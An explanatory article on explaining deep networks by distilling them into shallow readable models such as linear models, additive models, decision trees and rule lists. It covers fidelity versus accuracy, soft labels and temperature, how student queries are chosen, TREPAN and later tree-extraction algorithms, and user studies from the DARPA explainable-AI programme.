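# Explaining deep networks by distilling them into shallow interpretable models

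## What it means to explain a deep network with a simpler model

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a row of medical measurements, into a prediction by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers automatically, and the resulting network often predicts well without anyone being able to say how. One way to explain such a network is to train a second, much simpler model to reproduce its outputs and then interpret the simpler model. Researchers call this mimic learning, or distillation for explanation. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for newcomers to the field, lists it as one of three basic approaches, alongside methods that highlight the influential parts of an input and networks that produce an explanation with each output.

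### What a deep network computes

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers. Each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, then adds up the products and a constant. In many networks, the unit then replaces a negative sum with zero. The layer passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

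Each step here is easy to follow, but a weight has no fixed meaning because its effect depends on the unit's other inputs. Suppose a unit with two inputs, a and b, outputs 2a − 3b + 1, or zero if that sum is negative. When b is 0, raising a from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 5. When b is 2, the same change has no effect because the sum is negative for both values of a. A deep network has thousands of such units, which take the outputs of other units as inputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) describe a speech recognition network with eight hidden layers of 2,560 units each and about 85 million parameters, which they called slightly outdated even then.

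Besides being large, a deep network is hard to explain because it builds its own intermediate features from raw data, and these features have no names. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) points out that in older machine learning, people designed the input features and the model only had to map them to an output. Some of a deep network's features are recognisable. In image networks, units in the early layers respond to corners and textures, and units in later layers respond to faces. But a unit that responds to human faces may also respond to animal faces, and the network's representation of a single object is spread over many units. The weights specify everything the network computes, but not in a form that resembles rules.

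### Models a person can read

A shallow model, in the sense that matters for explanation, is one whose route from input to output a person can follow. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants for the risk of default, with higher scores meaning more risk. A linear model for this might be:

score = 0.5 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.02 × (income in thousands)

An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 gets a score of 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 1.3. Each missed payment adds 0.8 for every applicant. Even in a model this simple, weights are hard to compare when features come on different scales, as Du and colleagues mention. The income weight of 0.02 is much smaller than the missed-payment weight of 0.8, but a difference of 40,000 in income changes the score as much as one missed payment does.

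An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each fixed weight with a curve, called the feature shape. The income curve might fall steeply up to 30,000 and then stay flat, meaning that income above that point makes no further difference to the prediction. To get a prediction, one reads the height off each curve and adds the heights together.

A decision tree is a series of tests. For example, a tree might rate a borrower as high risk if they have missed two or more payments. If they have missed fewer, it rates them as medium risk if their income is below 25,000 and low risk otherwise. The path from the top of the tree to the final answer is the explanation of that case. A rule list arranges the tests in a single column. It might rate a borrower as high risk if they have missed at least three payments, otherwise as low risk if their income exceeds 60,000, and otherwise as medium risk. The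 first rule that applies decides the rating, so each rule is used only if none of the rules above it applied.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are a borderline case. They combine the outputs of many trees by voting or adding, so each prediction from a 300-tree ensemble depends on 300 paths. People usually interpret them through summaries, such as how often the trees split on a feature or how much accuracy those splits add. Such a summary can show that missed payments matter a great deal, but not whether they raise or lower the score.

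### Teacher, student and the fitting problem

In mimic learning, the trained deep network is the teacher and the shallow model is the student. Practitioners run the teacher on a set of inputs, called the query set, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. These outputs can be the teacher's top class alone, its logits, or its full set of class probabilities, known as a soft label. This training doesn't require the true outcomes.

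Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the goal as an optimisation problem. With f for the teacher, g for the student and 𝒢 for a class of readable models (say, all decision trees with at most 15 tests), it is:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

L measures how far g(x) is from f(x). For a numerical output, it is often the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the query set. R measures how complicated the student is, for example by counting its leaves or the features it uses. λ sets how much mismatch to accept in return for a simpler student.

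Most students match their teacher only approximately, and fitting compares the two on only a finite set of inputs. Exact students do exist for some teachers. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that converts a tree ensemble into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output on every input. Even deciding whether a given tree and a given ensemble always agree is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the models grow.

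Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs, while accuracy is how well a model predicts the true outcomes. If the teacher is wrong about two of ten loan applicants, a student that agrees with it on all ten has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. A student that instead gets one of those two applicants right predicts better but explains the teacher less well, because its accuracy rises to 90% and its fidelity drops to 90%.

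Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a real case of this gap in data on medical insurance costs. A linear student closely matched a small neural network, with an R² of 0.92 (R² is the share of variation that a model reproduces, and 1 is perfect). Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the student only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the true costs scored 0.78, so it would have been a better guide to what drives insurance costs than the student was.

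Explanations also differ in scope. A model-level, or global, explanation describes how the teacher behaves over all the inputs of interest. For the bank, it might be a tree showing which combinations of income and missed payments lead to a high score across the applicant pool. An instance-level, or local, explanation describes why the teacher gave one output for one input. For the bank, it might be the finding that one applicant's three missed payments raised the score by more than the applicant's income lowered it.

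### Replacing, auditing or explaining the teacher

How to judge a student model depends on its purpose. When the student is meant to replace the teacher, its accuracy matters most, and fidelity to the teacher is only a means to that accuracy. If the student is also readable, the teacher no longer needs explaining, because people can directly inspect the model that makes the decisions.

An auditor wants to know whether the teacher does something it should not, such as penalising applicants from certain postcodes. Auditors often cannot inspect the model's internals and can only send it inputs and observe its outputs, which is all that mimic learning requires. They need the student to match the teacher closely for the groups that may be treated unfairly, and high average fidelity over all applicants can hide a poor match for those groups.

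In the remaining use, the teacher stays deployed and the student runs alongside it to show people what the teacher is responding to. Every disagreement between them is then a fault in the explanation. If the student agrees with the teacher on 95% of cases, its explanations in the other 5% are for predictions the teacher did not make.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to this last arrangement and argues for models that are interpretable from the start. On this view, an approximate student adds another layer of opacity and possible error. The objection is hard to answer when the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher, because there is then little reason to keep the teacher. It is weaker when the teacher predicts clearly better than any readable model trained so far, and it does not help an auditor who has no say in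 which model the bank runs.

A student describes the teacher's behaviour, not its internal steps. Two networks with different weights but the same outputs on the query set would lead to the same student. So if the student is a tree that tests missed payments first, the network may not do so first, and may contain nothing that corresponds to that test. Evidence about the network's internal steps has to come from other methods. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) distinguishes distillation from intervention, in which researchers alter a network's internal activations and observe how the prediction changes, and describes intervention as giving more direct evidence of causes within the model.

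### From rule extraction to distillation

Attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks were common by the early 1990s. Many of the methods worked only with special architectures or training procedures. Others assumed that each hidden unit behaved roughly like an on-off switch, and tended to produce rule sets far too long to understand. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that treats the network as an oracle. It queries the network without examining its internals and grows a decision tree from the outputs. This made extraction an ordinary learning problem with the network as the target, so the method could in principle work on any opaque model.

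*Model Compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) took the next step, though its aim was to make models smaller rather than interpretable. It trained small models to imitate ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which took too much space and time for uses such as web search or hearing aids. According to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014), which later applied the same technique to deep networks, the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

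Ba and Caruana trained networks to identify the sounds in speech recordings from the TIMIT dataset. A network with a single hidden layer, trained on the true labels, had an error rate of 23.1%, while a deep network of about the same size reached 21.9%. They then trained another single-layer network to match the averaged logits of nine deep convolutional networks, and its error rate was 21.6%. Imitation let the shallow model reach an accuracy that it could not reach from the true labels. The result is often relevant to explanation but easy to over-read, because "shallow" here means one hidden layer. That layer had about 8,000 units, so the network was no easier to read than a deep one.

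Hinton and colleagues named the technique distillation. They argued that if a network's knowledge is seen as its mapping from inputs to outputs, a model of another form can have the same knowledge by reproducing that mapping. This is harder to see when people identify the knowledge with the network's weights, as they tend to do. They also pointed out that a network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and that the ratios between these probabilities contain information about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67.

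Compression and explanation thus use the same method but choose the student from different classes of model. A small neural network is much more flexible than a tree with 15 tests, so success in compression does not guarantee that a readable student will match its teacher as closely.

### The DARPA programme and the Texas A&M project

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, drew up a programme on explainable artificial intelligence in 2015, which ran from 2017 to 2021 according to the website of its software toolkit, XAITK. The programme aimed to help people who rely on AI systems, such as intelligence analysts reviewing recommendations, understand them and trust them to the right degree. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the strategies it backed, which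 were changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, training models that are interpretable from the start, and "model induction", or experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate, explainable model of it. Mimic learning fits this last description.

One of the eleven was at Texas A&M University. Nira (2017), in *U.S. Defense Department Funding $1.6 Million Algorithm Study At Texas A&M*, names the computer scientist Xia Hu as principal investigator, with Eric Ragan, a visualisation researcher, and Shuiwang Ji of Washington State University. The project was titled "Transforming Deep Learning to Harness the Interpretability of Shallow Models". Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes its plan to use deep models for prediction and shallow models for explanation, so the shallow models would not replace the deep ones.

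The project was distinctive because its system combined model-level and instance-level explanations in several linked interactive views, with heat maps and topic clusters to show which features drove a prediction. For image classification, the team used linear models and gradient-boosted trees to explain the deep classifier as a whole, and highlighted patches of the image to explain single predictions. Other versions worked on posts from online health forums and on news, including a fake-news detector called XFake. Ragan planned to start with displays as simple as bar charts, test whether they conveyed the most important information, and only then add detail.

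DARPA also considered testing important. Gunning and Aha argued that no automatic score could show whether an explanation was effective, and that experiments had to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task and whether their trust was appropriate. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's studies by July 2021. The studies covered many kinds of explanation besides mimic learning. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

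## Choosing the inputs and labels the student learns from

Fitting a student requires choosing which inputs to run the teacher on and which form of its output to record. A poor choice of either can lead to a bad explanation, even if the student fits the recorded outputs well.

### Top class, soft label or logit

Suppose a network sorts loan applicants into low, medium and high risk, and its logits for one applicant are 6, 4 and −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003.

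A student that sees only the top class, low risk, cannot distinguish this applicant from one whom the network rates as low risk with 99.9% probability. The second number in the soft label, 0.12, is the probability of medium risk. If it rises to 0.45 for a similar applicant with one more missed payment, the student can learn that missed payments raise the risk, even though the top class is the same for both. The third number, 0.0003, is the probability of high risk. For an applicant with logits of 6, 4 and −6, it would be 0.000005, about 55 times lower, but both numbers are so close to zero that the difference hardly affects the usual training loss.

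Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here v is the teacher's list of logits. At a temperature of 4, the first applicant's probabilities become about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the second's become 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The order of the classes stays the same, but the third probability now differs enough between the two applicants to influence the student. The student trains at the same temperature, then returns to a temperature of 1.

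One of their experiments with handwritten digits shows how much a student can learn from the small probabilities. They removed every 3 from the query set, so the student, a small neural network, never saw one during training. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its built-in constant for that class was far too low. After they raised the constant, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

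The particular probabilities in a teacher's soft labels can matter much more than the softening itself. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a tenth of the teacher's training data, a student that learned from the true labels reached 35.4% accuracy. Spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes added 0.4 percentage points, while the teacher's soft labels added 25.5. With all the data, the soft labels added only 2.1 points. The teacher's top class alone helped less than its soft labels, especially when data were scarce, so an auditor who can obtain only the top class will probably need many more queries.

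### When to match logits

The alternative to raising the temperature is to skip softmax and minimise the squared difference between the student's logits, z, and the teacher's. The two methods are closely related. When the student minimises the usual loss, cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit for class i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where q is the student's softened probabilities. At a high temperature, e^(x/T) is roughly 1 + x/T. If each model's logits also sum to zero over the N classes, the slope becomes

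$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

which is the slope of a squared error on the logits, up to a constant factor. So logit matching is what soft labels turn into at very high temperatures.

Adding 10 to all of an applicant's logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but greatly changes the squared error. Subtracting each case's average logit first satisfies the condition that the logits sum to zero (6, 4 and −2 become 3.33, 1.33 and −4.67). It also keeps the student from using its few parts to fit an offset that has no effect on the prediction.

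Logit matching suits students that predict numbers, such as regression trees and additive models, because their standard fitting methods already minimise squared error. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) fitted a single tree to all ten logits of a digit-recognition network. The tree reached 71.2% accuracy at a depth of six tests and 86.6% at a depth of ten, against 68.5% and 84.5% for the better of two trees trained on the true labels. The network scored 99.25%, so the deeper tree must have disagreed with it on more than 12% of the test digits. Liu, Wang and Matwin did not try soft labels. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (2019), which distilled a large language model, compared soft labels with logits and found squared error on logits slightly better in preliminary experiments.

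A very small student may do worse with logits. The teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues used students with at least 300 units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best, which suggests that students with little capacity do better when they ignore the most negative logits. This may also apply to readable trees, which usually have even less capacity.

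Even with two classes, the choice between fitting logits and fitting probabilities affects which errors count most. A change in probability from 0.98 to 0.999 moves the gap between the logits by 3.0, while a change from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it by only 0.4. Squared error on that gap therefore penalises a student more than 50 times as heavily for missing the first change. If the bank wants to understand its borderline decisions, it should fit the probabilities.

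### Where the queries come from

The teacher's own training data are realistic and the easiest inputs to get. But a large network often fits its training data almost perfectly. If it classifies every training case correctly, its top classes match the true labels, and the query set contains none of the mistakes that an explanation might need to expose. The soft labels can also become less informative, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). Their 56-layer image networks were so confident on training images that, at a temperature of 1, a student trained on the averaged outputs of three networks did no better than a student trained on the outputs of one. A temperature of 4 brought out the differences.

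Fresh inputs avoid this problem, and they don't need true labels. A bank can use last month's applications long before it knows who will default. But often all the available data went into training the teacher. Fresh data can also come from a different population than the one the explanation is meant to cover, or contain too few of the rare cases that matter most to an auditor.

Since the teacher gives an output for any input, one can also make up new inputs. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) added random noise to the numerical features of real cases and occasionally switched a category to a neighbouring one. This is easy and gives an unlimited supply of inputs, but changing features separately breaks the correlations between them and can produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The teacher's training did not determine its output for such a person,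 and a tree with 15 tests may use several of them to reproduce that output. Stanton and colleagues tried extreme versions with images, mixing in random pixels or photographs of house numbers. Both reduced the student's accuracy and fidelity.

A generative model is meant to preserve the links between features by learning what real inputs look like. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial cases while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. In *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) compared GAN samples with training data and with MUNGE, the method from *Model Compression* that perturbs cases by mixing the features of similar ones. The teachers were forests of 500 trees, and the student was a single tree. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random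 positive case above a random negative one.

| What the single tree learned from | Particle collisions, 1,000 cases (accuracy) | Telescope signals (AUC) | Web pages (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with true labels | 56.2% | 0.785 | 0.731 |
| Training data with teacher's outputs | 56.5% | 0.895 | 0.856 |
| MUNGE data with teacher's outputs | 58.3% | 0.909 | 0.878 |
| GAN data with teacher's outputs | 59.0% | 0.918 | 0.882 |
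| *The teacher itself* | 66.4% | 0.935 | 0.889 |

The first two rows use the same inputs, so the gain between them in the last two columns comes entirely from replacing true labels with the teacher's probabilities. Generated inputs add a smaller gain, some of which may come from quantity, because there were nine GAN cases for every real one. These results are for accuracy, not fidelity. The trees also had no depth limit, so a tree small enough to read might gain less. If the GAN rarely produces some kinds of cases, such as applicants over 70, the student learns little about how the teacher treats them.

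Even when a student matches its teacher well, its tests can depend on which queries happened to be generated, so a stable explanation may take more queries than a close match. Zhou and colleagues distilled one forest into a five-level tree 100 times, each time generating new queries within each branch as the tree grew. With at most 10,000 queries per split, the trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases, and more queries barely improved that, but all 100 runs produced the same tree only when the limit was a million. On a depression questionnaire with 836 real patients, only 86 of 100 runs produced the most common tree, even with a limit of 500,000 queries per split.

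### When a capable student still fails to match

Stanton and colleagues tested whether a student with enough capacity and enough queries will end up copying its teacher. Their students were neural networks trained on the teacher's outputs, without true labels. They measured how often the student and teacher chose the same top class on unseen test images.

In an easy case, researchers trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then trained an identical network to imitate it, using the standard 60,000 training digits and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the two networks agreed on more than 99% of test images, as expected.

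They then did the same with a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have copied it perfectly. Adding up to 50,000 GAN images to the query set raised agreement on the test set, but it stayed below 80%, and the student's test accuracy fell. With few queries, the student had copied its teacher imperfectly and been more accurate than it, and copying it more closely brought the student's accuracy down towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an average of three networks, which was more accurate than any single student, agreement and accuracy rose together. This fits Liu, Fusi and Mackey's result on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, where adding GAN images raised a weak student's accuracy from 71.5% to 76.7%.

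Stanton and colleagues then tested the possible causes. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. Another type of network did no better, and agreement was about 86% both on the much larger ImageNet collection and on film reviews. They also tried many ways of varying the query images. The best was blending pairs of images at a temperature of 4, which reached 86% agreement with a five-network teacher, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. They then split the training images in half and trained the teacher on one half. A student trained on the other half matched the teacher more closely than one trained on the teacher's half, but was less accurate. Using both halves worked best overall, but agreement still peaked at about 85%.

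The main cause of the mismatch between student and teacher was optimisation, the search for good weights during training. Students did not fully match their teachers even on the query set itself. Agreement there was 95% with 50,000 GAN images and fell to 60% under the heaviest image distortions. Training a 20-layer student for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the query set only from 79% to 83%. The strongest evidence came from starting the student with a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training still ended in a poor match, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement. A matching set of weights therefore existed, but ordinary training did not find it from a random start. Extra queries helped so little because they make the search harder, even though they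 specify the teacher's behaviour more fully.

These results only partly apply to readable students. A linear model fitted by squared error has no such search problem because its best weights can be calculated directly, so a poor match means the model is too simple or the queries are wrong. Decision trees do have this problem, because the usual algorithm picks one test at a time and never revises it. A tree that matches poorly therefore doesn't rule out a better one of the same size.

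### What later work has added

Researchers still disagree about why students match their teachers poorly. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes it as unclear whether the cause is optimisation or too little capacity. It reports that even a weak student can learn if the targets start simple and become more complex as the teacher trains. *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022) raised agreement by changing how the teacher is trained. Neither method helps much with a network already in use, because retraining it would produce a different network to explain.

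*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that the mismatch between student and teacher is systematic. Gradient descent, the standard training method, favours some solutions over others, and distillation strengthens this preference, which exaggerates the student's confidence. This can improve accuracy, but it is a defect in an explanation because the student's probabilities then misstate how sure the teacher is.

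Later studies differ on how closely a student's accuracy tracks its fidelity. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a closer link than the 2021 results suggested. Across different amounts of data, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also agreed more with their teachers, though never completely. But *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models, and in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy gains varied between pairs of image networks while agreement hardly changed. Anyone using a student to explain its teacher therefore has to measure fidelity directly.

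For the same reason, the student is best trained without the true labels. Hinton and colleagues recommended including them to improve accuracy, but Stanton and colleagues found that including them did not consistently improve the student's agreement with the teacher, and usually reduced it when the teacher was an ensemble.

### A procedure for choosing and holding out queries

1. Write down which inputs the explanation should cover, such as all applications from the past year. Collect real examples that the teacher did not train on, including enough from any group of special interest.
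2. Before generating anything, divide these examples into a query set, a validation set and a test set. Keep all records of one person in the same set. Make perturbed or generated cases only from the query set, since a slightly altered copy of a test case would make the student look better than it is.
3. Run the teacher on all three sets and save the logits, from which one can calculate soft labels at any temperature. If the system returns only probabilities, their logarithms give the logits up to a constant, provided it hasn't rounded the small ones to zero.
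4. Fit a first student on the real queries alone. Add the teacher's training data, then generated cases, and keep each addition only if it improves fidelity on the validation set. Choose between logits and soft labels, and set the temperature, in the same way.
5. Draw a new query set, refit, and compare the two students' tests or curves. If they differ in ways that would change the explanation, add queries or simplify the student.
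6. Measure fidelity on the test set once, at the end, both overall and for each group of interest.

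## Fitting a decision tree or a list of rules to the whole network

When a decision tree is trained on a fixed set of queries, each node has less data as the tree gets deeper. With 10,000 queries and even splits, about 310 reach each node after five splits and only about 10 after ten, so the lower splits may reflect little more than chance. Tree-extraction algorithms avoid this by generating extra queries at each node.

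### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training examples and replace the true labels with the network's classes. Estimate how the values of each feature are distributed.
2. Start with a single node, and at each later step pick the node where a split could raise fidelity the most. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree currently disagrees with the network. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03. It comes before a node that 5% reach, with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.
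3. Gather at least 1,000 cases at that node. These are the training examples that reach it, plus random inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it. The network labels the random inputs.
4. Find the single test that best separates the classes, then try to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Turn a new branch into a leaf if further queries show with high confidence that nearly all inputs there get the same class. Stop when no nodes remain to split or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

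An m-of-n test can make a tree much smaller. For example, one such test can check whether at least two of three conditions hold (a missed payment, an income below 25,000, a previous default), while a tree of ordinary tests needs five.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four small networks, each with no more than 40 hidden units. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On the largest dataset, where the task was to find the protein-coding parts of DNA, the tree had 10 tests and was 91.4% accurate. C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm trained on the true labels, needed 155 tests to reach 90.3%. But TREPAN's 10 tests contained 36 conditions in total, so the number of tests understates the tree's complexity.

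TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution, so its queries can include the 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

### Sampling at a leaf and choosing a split

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm that preserves more of the links between features. It first fits a Gaussian mixture, which represents the data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. One cluster might contain young people with short work histories and another older people with long ones, so the sampled ages and work histories roughly fit together. Within a cluster, the features still vary independently.

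The tests on the path to a leaf set limits on some of the features, such as an age above 50 and an income of at most 30,000. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies within these limits and picks a cluster at random with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws each feature from the part of the cluster's bell curve within the limits, so every draw reaches the leaf. The older "born-again" method of Breiman and Shang draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the leaf. If 1% of inputs reach a leaf, that method needs about 100,000 draws to get 1,000 useful ones.

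The teacher labels the new inputs, and the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces their Gini impurity:

$$G = 1 - \sum_y p_y^2$$

Here p_y is the share of the node's inputs that the teacher assigns to class y. G is the probability that two inputs picked at random from the node have different classes, so it is zero when all the node's inputs have the same class.

Suppose the teacher classifies 400 of 1,000 queries as high risk and the other 600 as low risk. The impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. A split at age 50 puts 600 queries on the younger side, 60 of them high risk, and 400 on the older side, 340 of them high risk.

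- Younger side: 1 − 0.1² − 0.9² = 0.18
- Older side: 1 − 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.255
- Average, weighted by the number of queries: 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.255 = 0.21

The split therefore reduces impurity by 0.27. The algorithm calculates this reduction for every feature and threshold and keeps the split with the largest one. If the tree stops here, it predicts low risk for the younger side and high risk for the older side. These predictions match the teacher's on 540 + 340 = 880 queries, or 88%, compared with 60% for predicting low risk for everyone.

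Impurity is a better guide than agreement because a useful split may not raise agreement immediately. Suppose a cholesterol test divides the 400 older queries into a group of 250, 240 of them high risk, and a group of 150, 100 of them high risk. The tree still labels both groups "high risk", so agreement stays at 88%. But impurity falls by another 0.016, and most of the older low-risk cases are now in the smaller group, where a further test may separate them.

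Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of queries per node grows, the tree approaches the one the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. More queries therefore reduce the effect of sampling noise, but they don't guarantee high fidelity, because even with unlimited data the procedure limits the tree's size and chooses its tests one at a time.

### Fidelity and stability

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees grown by CART, the usual algorithm for building a tree one test at a time. The table shows their results for neural-network teachers. F1 runs from 0 to 1. For a given class, it combines the share of the tree's assignments that match the teacher's with the share of the teacher's assignments that the tree reproduces.

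| Data | Cases | Measure of fidelity | Their algorithm | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | 366 | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | Squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The new algorithm did better on every dataset, but often not by much. The prostate data covers just 97 patients, so a single patient in the test set can account for a gap of 0.022. The teacher can matter more than the algorithm. On student grades, the same algorithm had a squared error of 0.40 when imitating a random forest and 4.27 when imitating the neural network, though on fuel economy the two errors were almost the same (2.29 and 2.37). Good results with a forest therefore may not carry over to a deep network.

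The gain in stability was larger. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same test, with the same threshold, at the same position. The share of matching tests was 0.52 for their algorithm and 0.22 for the born-again method with 2,000 samples per node, and 0.67 and 0.25 with 20,000. Even with the larger sample, about a third of their algorithm's tests changed from one extraction to the next. A later algorithm, TREPAC, uses learning theory to estimate in advance how many queries a tree of a given size needs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies it to language models in a study of gender bias.

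Larger trees can follow the teacher more closely, but they soon stop being readable. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distilled neural networks that control groups of agents into trees with about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Software can check trees of that size for safety properties, but a person has to rely on summaries, such as the finding that 18% of the tests concerned the distance to the nearest target.

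### What people learned from the trees

To find out whether people could use the trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student answered five questions about a 31-node tree and five matching questions about a rule list, both of which explained the same diabetes model. For one question, students had to identify which patients a programme to help smokers quit should target. The students were more accurate with the tree, although it was much larger than the list (p = 0.02).

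One pair of questions tested whether participants understood which parts of the model apply to which patients. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, but 65% did with the list, because many failed to notice that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. The two questions were not identical, because the researchers had to adapt the wording to each model. Doctors or loan officers might also find trees harder than machine-learning students do.

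The diabetes model was a random forest, not a neural network, and it performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.24 against the true diagnoses. But the tree fitted to it revealed a serious fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk, and the rest as high risk. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses had no known link with diabetes. After looking at the tree, the physician suggested that patients with one of them had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes.

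The records fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than patients with one. The researchers also confirmed that the forest itself showed the pattern, so it was not an artefact of the tree. A clinic that used the forest to decide who needed preventive care might have withdrawn that care from the patients it was helping. A ranking of features by importance would not have revealed the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the forest's top 40.

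Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) had also used extracted trees to debug neural networks in an earlier workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. They trained ten networks to identify the origin of wines from chemical measurements. Five had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the other five scored at most 0.741. A test on chlorides near the top of the extracted tree was an almost perfect sign of a bad network, so the researchers knew where to look for the problem.

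The workshop paper also shows that an auditor cannot assume the teacher ignores a feature that is missing from the tree. Of ten trees extracted from forests that predicted student grades, seven included a test on gender. For those seven, the forest's average prediction differed between male and female students by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. For the other three, the difference was still 0.11 to 0.32 points.

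### Soft decision trees

An ordinary test on one feature, such as whether a single pixel is dark, says little about an image. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that combine all the features. At node i, an input x goes right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where w_i contains a weight for every feature, b_i is a constant, σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharp the split is. Each leaf has a fixed list of class probabilities. Because small changes to the weights have smooth effects, gradient descent can adjust all the tests together, instead of fixing the first one before trying the second. During training, a penalty keeps nodes from sending almost everything to one side.

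On handwritten digits, a soft tree with eight levels of tests reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when also trained on a network's outputs. The network scored 99.21%. The distilled soft tree was about ten points more accurate than the ordinary tree of depth ten that Liu, Wang and Matwin distilled. On measurements of printed letters, distillation raised a soft tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but its teacher, a group of networks, scored 95.9%. The tree and its teacher must therefore have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the test letters.

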